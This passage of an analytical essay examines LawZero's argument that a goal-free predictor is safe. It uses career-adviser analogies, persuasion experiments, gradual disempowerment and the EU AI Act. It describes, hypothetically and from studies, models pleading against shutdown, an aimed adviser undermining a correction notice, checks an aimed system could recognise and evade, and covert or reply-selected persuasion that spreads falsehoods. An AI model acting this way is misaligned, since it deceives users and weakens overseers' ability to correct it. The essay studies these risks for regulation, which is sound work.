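2. It is not goal-directed, so it gives no answer for the sake of an outcome in the world.
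3. So it has no reason to seek power, deceive people in a coordinated way or work around attempts to correct it.
4. So it is safe.

LawZero defends claims close to the first three for its proposed predictor, but not the last.

### From having no goal to having no reason to resist

The claim that the adviser has no goal needs its own evidence, because the recruiting adviser has a goal and also only gives information. If the claim is true, step 3 largely follows. Bengio and colleagues cite theoretical arguments that self-preservation and power are useful for almost any objective, so a capable system that pursues an objective will tend to seek them. The recruiting adviser aims to produce engineers, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it can't recruit anyone once it is off. The accurate adviser has no such reason, because it isn't trying to produce anything.

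Imitation leaves a gap in this inference. Bengio and colleagues warn that a language model trained to predict text may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. If someone tells such a model that she is about to switch it off, it may plead with her because characters in stories do. A single such plea is like the skewed adviser's bias, since nothing selected it for its effect. But people also change tactics when pleading fails, and a good enough imitation would do the same. The model's answers would then depend on what works, which is steering. So step 3 is only as secure as step 2, which has to be true of everything the system does in use, including when it plays a character.

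Errors could also form a harmful pattern by chance. LawZero's bound says this is very unlikely, if its assumptions hold.

An adviser with no reason to deceive people may still lack a reason to protect them. If students stopped consulting anyone else, for example, an accurate adviser wouldn't tell the university unless somebody asked.

### What a missing target buys

Checks work better on a system that isn't trying to pass them. Suppose the university surveys graduates, reads a sample of transcripts and sends in questions from invented students, and each check has a 60% chance of revealing a given bias. If the checks fail independently, the probability that all three miss the bias is 0.4³, or about 6%, and a fourth check of the same quality cuts that to under 3%. An adviser that was trying to recruit students and could recognise the invented ones would answer those honestly, so adding more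 invented students might not help.

The checks on an unaimed bias may not be independent either. If they all rely on salary figures from the same engineering association, they could all miss the same thing. But the adviser didn't create this blind spot, and it won't look for another when somebody fixes this one.

Corrections also last longer when the influence is not aimed. Suppose staff put a notice above every answer from the skewed adviser saying that it overstates the case for engineering, and the share of students who follow its advice falls from 75% to 60%. Of a thousand students, 600 now become engineers instead of 750. The accurate adviser would have produced 500, so the notice removes 150 of the 250 extra engineers. The skewed adviser does not change its answers in response, but a recruiting adviser that could write whole paragraphs might tell students that the notice referred to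 an older version, and persuade some of them to follow its advice again.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on warnings of this kind. Participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which was instructed to persuade them to support a policy and to hide that goal. Telling participants about the persuasive intent made the model less persuasive. The researchers didn't let the model know which participants had been told, so it couldn't adapt its arguments. The result therefore shows how well a warning works against a persuader that can't respond to it. A persuader that knew about the warning might do better.

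### What LawZero's guarantee leaves out

Step 4 fails because a system can do serious harm without having any reason to. Bengio and colleagues limit their safety argument to harm from hidden goals in the predictor, and list the harms it doesn't cover. The examples in the right-hand column apply their list to a career adviser.

| Outside the safety argument | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| Honest, uncoordinated mistakes from too little data or computing power | The adviser underrates nursing because few nurses appear in its records |
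| Misuse of an honest predictor | A recruiter asks which students would be easiest to persuade |
| Hazards that the data don't reveal | No record yet shows that a new course leads to poor jobs |
| Data or starting assumptions that somebody has engineered | An industry body selects true records that favour engineering |
| Questions and texts designed to trick the system | A brochure contains hidden instructions to praise engineering |
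| Agentic software built around the predictor | A program enrols students automatically on the strength of its forecasts |
| Several predictors that interact | Two universities' advisers each forecast what the other's students will do |

Honest mistakes become more serious as more people rely on the same system. Human careers advisers have biases too, but not all the same ones. Suppose a thousand advisers see a thousand students each, and each adviser's bias randomly raises or lowers the share who become engineers by five percentage points. The biases mostly cancel out, and the total number of engineers is typically off by about 1,600. If all million students use one AI adviser with a five-point bias, the total is off by 50,000. The biases of human advisers who trained at the same college would cancel out less, but those advisers would still sometimes disagree. Students could tell from the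 disagreement that somebody must be wrong, which they can't do if they all use the same AI adviser.

Fornasiere and colleagues expect that somebody will have to restrict and regulate access to the Scientist AI to limit misuse. They are optimistic that a public version might need only two constraints. Users could ask only for facts, and they couldn't ask about the behaviour of agents, because someone could otherwise learn how to make a drug by asking what an expert chemist would do. Another copy of the system would filter out these questions and others likely to cause significant harm. The rule about agents would also block useful questions, such as a student asking how employers would react to a year off.

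The exclusion of agentic software matters because a larger system can have a target that its parts lack. Miehling and colleagues argue that language models, people and their environment can together have a kind of collective agency, even when the processes inside each model are much simpler. A predictor could honestly estimate how each of a hundred sentences would affect a student's career choice. If a recruiting program then sent her the sentence with the greatest effect, the program and the predictor together would be steering her.

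### When people can no longer do without the answers

Dependence undermines one of the assumptions behind the guarantee, though it isn't on LawZero's list. The guardrail compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of giving none. Bengio and colleagues say this assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and that cases where withholding is itself risky need a separate analysis.

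Switching the system off becomes riskier as people come to rely on it. Suppose a university had ten careers advisers, who could each see a hundred students a year, and kept only two after it bought an AI adviser. If staff discover a bias in the AI five years later, they can switch it off, but 800 of that year's thousand students will then get no advice. The university may reasonably decide to keep a system it knows is biased. The AI hasn't resisted correction, but switching it off now would do much more harm than it would have at the start.

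Accuracy doesn't prevent this, and may even speed it up, because people have less reason to keep an alternative to a source that is nearly always right. Miehling and colleagues mention earlier research on "agency loss", in which AI systems that correctly follow people's intentions still make those people more predictable and dependent.

### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this worry to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their economies, cultures and states without any sudden takeover or coordinated power-seeking by AI.

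The argument starts with why these institutions serve people reasonably well today. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but the institutions also need people. For over a century, about 60% of US GDP has gone to workers, who spend their wages on what they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers, which has given them a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

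If AI does most of this work more cheaply, institutions will need people less and have less reason to serve them. Firms that insist on close human oversight will lose business to firms that don't. People's losses of influence can also reinforce one another, as when companies that profit from replacing workers use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough to prevent these losses.

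An AI that only gives information could contribute to people gradually losing influence over decisions they still formally make. For example, if managers who overrule an accurate forecasting system usually do worse, most will stop overruling it, and their successors may never learn how to judge its advice.

Even if step 3 is true and an unaimed system wouldn't try to stop people from changing course, they may still meet a lot of resistance from those who benefit from it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these companies, investors and officials have goals of their own, and can lobby, advertise and threaten to move abroad.

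Another reply is that people might stay rich by owning shares in AI companies or receiving payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility and call it relative disempowerment. People could be better off than today and still have little say in what the economy produces. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends partly on values, and someone who cares mainly about living standards may find it tolerable. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a worse version, in which people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

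*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because advanced AI depends on power stations, chip factories and political stability. If institutions decayed badly enough, progress might stall. This objection is strongest against scenarios with visible collapse. In the milder scenario, the economy appears to thrive throughout, so progress need not be interrupted.

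It is also unclear how much of the argument applies to systems with no goals. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to follow harmful incentives more effectively than people do, for example by finding content that exploits psychological weaknesses. A system that did this would be steering towards attention or profit, not towards human disempowerment. Their argument therefore supports the claim that people could lose control without any system aiming at that result, but gives less support to the claim that this could happen if no system aimed at anything. The argument about dependence on labour and judgement applies to systems without goals, but the paper offers mechanisms and historical comparisons, not measurements of how far this would go.

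### What aim adds to persuasion

If aim matters for safety, it would help to know how much more a system influences people when its influence is aimed. Three sets of large experiments led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, provide part of the answer.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models. Each model was told to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Compared with a group that had no persuasive conversation, models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved it by 10.60 points. Both sets of models were trying to persuade, so the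 difference of about 2.3 points comes from the method and not from having an aim.

In the same experiments, a forecaster was used to steer. It was trained to predict how far each possible reply would shift a person's opinion. A chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one with the highest forecast. This raised the persuasive effect of two open Llama models by 2.32 points on average, but that of commercial models by only 0.63 points. The smaller Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Training the chatbots to copy successful conversations made no significant difference. The forecaster only supplied numbers, and the system became more persuasive because the software used them to pick replies.

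Choosing replies this way also reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The falsehoods may have been a by-product, since telling a model to make up information didn't make it significantly more persuasive. A system can therefore mislead people as a side effect of steering them.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with people who had the same aim. Elite debaters, who had prepared and could win cash bonuses, moved opinion by 8.3 points relative to a chat about a non-political topic. The AI models moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models averaged 294 words per reply, and the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information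 it supplies and how fast. An AI adviser that isn't trying to move opinion in a particular direction can supply just as much information, but it has no reason to make all of it support one side.

Information matters less for getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 UK adults to consider signing real petitions. Participants who talked with a model that was trying to persuade them were more likely to sign than those who had a neutral chat, by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Of eight strategies, giving information about the issue increased signing the least, by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy, which let the model choose among all the techniques during the conversation, increased it by 23.7 points. An aimed system can choose techniques according to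 what works, and on these figures that freedom increased signing by up to 7.5 points. Participants were paid and signing a petition takes little effort, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere.

These results don't show how much of the influence came from the aim, because the control groups either had no persuasive conversation or talked about something else. The measured effects therefore combine what participants learned about the issue with what the attempt to persuade them added. A better comparison would use a model that discussed the same petition without taking a side. If that model raised signatures by 10 points and the persuasive model raised them by 16, the aim would account for 6 points.

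*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes closer to this comparison. Participants chose products, some of them sponsored, with help from a chatbot. The share who picked a sponsored product rose sharply when the researchers told the chatbot to persuade them. More than half still picked one when they knew in advance that the chatbot would promote certain products. When the chatbot was told to hide its persuasive intent, the share was 40.7%. This suggests that hiding the steering may reduce a system's influence, which is good news for auditors, although 40.7% is still a large share.

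Users may not notice when a chatbot is steering them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 participants talked to a chatbot designed to shift their moral judgements and to a control chatbot, and found the two about equally likeable and convincing. The sample was small, and these ratings don't directly measure whether participants noticed the chatbot's aim, but a regulator shouldn't rely on users to report steering.

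### The EU AI Act

European law already has to decide what to do about aim and effect. The EU's AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include programs that only produce predictions or recommendations, so an information-only AI isn't exempt. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans certain manipulative systems. For the ban to apply, four things must be true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
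- It does so with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This causes them to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "or" means that a regulator doesn't have to prove an aim to distort behaviour if the system has that effect. The requirement about decisions tests causal influence. But a large effect alone is not enough, because the word "purposefully" still requires some aim.

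The skewed adviser probably falls outside the ban. It may lead thousands of students to decisions they wouldn't otherwise have made, but a wrong answer that comes from unbalanced data is hardly a purposefully manipulative technique. The fit-seeking adviser lies to students who do the opposite of what they hear. This is deceptive, but significant harm is hard to identify if the students end up in careers that suit them. The recruiting adviser is the most likely of the four to break the law, but a court would still have to decide whether an unsuitable career is a significant harm.

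The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices cover systems that learn to manipulate people, even if no person had that purpose. A system might learn this from training data full of manipulation, or because manipulating people earns it better feedback. The second case is close to a selection-based account. The guidelines don't bind courts, which have the final say on what the AI Act means.

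A company can break the rule without meaning to manipulate anyone, but its intent still affects the fine. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When authorities set the amount, they consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently.

### Aim, effect or both

A safety rule that applied only to steering systems would not cover the adviser whose five-point bias misdirects 50,000 students. It would also give companies a reason not to find out why one version of a product outperforms another, since a company that doesn't know can more easily deny having selected that version for its effects.

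A rule based only on effects would avoid both problems, and regulators could enforce it with randomised trials. But it would put an accurate medical reference that millions of people consult in the same class as a successful propaganda system. Counting only harmful effects would separate those two. It would still group a biased adviser with a recruiting adviser that does equal harm, even though only the recruiting adviser may work around a correction. Either rule would also miss a steering system that has few users so far.

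LawZero's three pillars combine the two, so an adviser with enormous influence and no goals is barely agentic. This is a reasonable result for agency, but a regulator who used the same score to measure danger would overlook the adviser's influence. Two separate scores avoid this, and they call for different precautions:

| | Small influence | Large influence |
|---|---|---|
| **No sign of steering** | Correct errors as people find them | Measure biases across all users, and keep other sources of advice available |
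| **Evidence of steering** | Identify the target before letting more people use the system, and test it without warning | Restrict use until independent testers have identified the target and shown that corrections last |

Separate scores for influence and aim can help a regulator decide what evidence to ask for before it allows or bans a product. Influence is usually easier to measure than aim, so the regulator could measure influence first and demand more evidence about aim as influence grows. For an adviser with 200 users, reading the transcripts might be enough. For one with ten million, the regulator could ask for the training records, the reasons for choosing each version, and the results of tests that reverse the effects of the advice.

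Both scores can change. A company can give an unaimed chatbot a target by adding one sentence to its instructions, as the persuasion experiments did, and the chatbot's number of users can grow tenfold in a year. The regulator would have to repeat the tests of aim whenever the company changed the model, its instructions or the software around it, and measure influence again as more people came to rely on the chatbot's answers.
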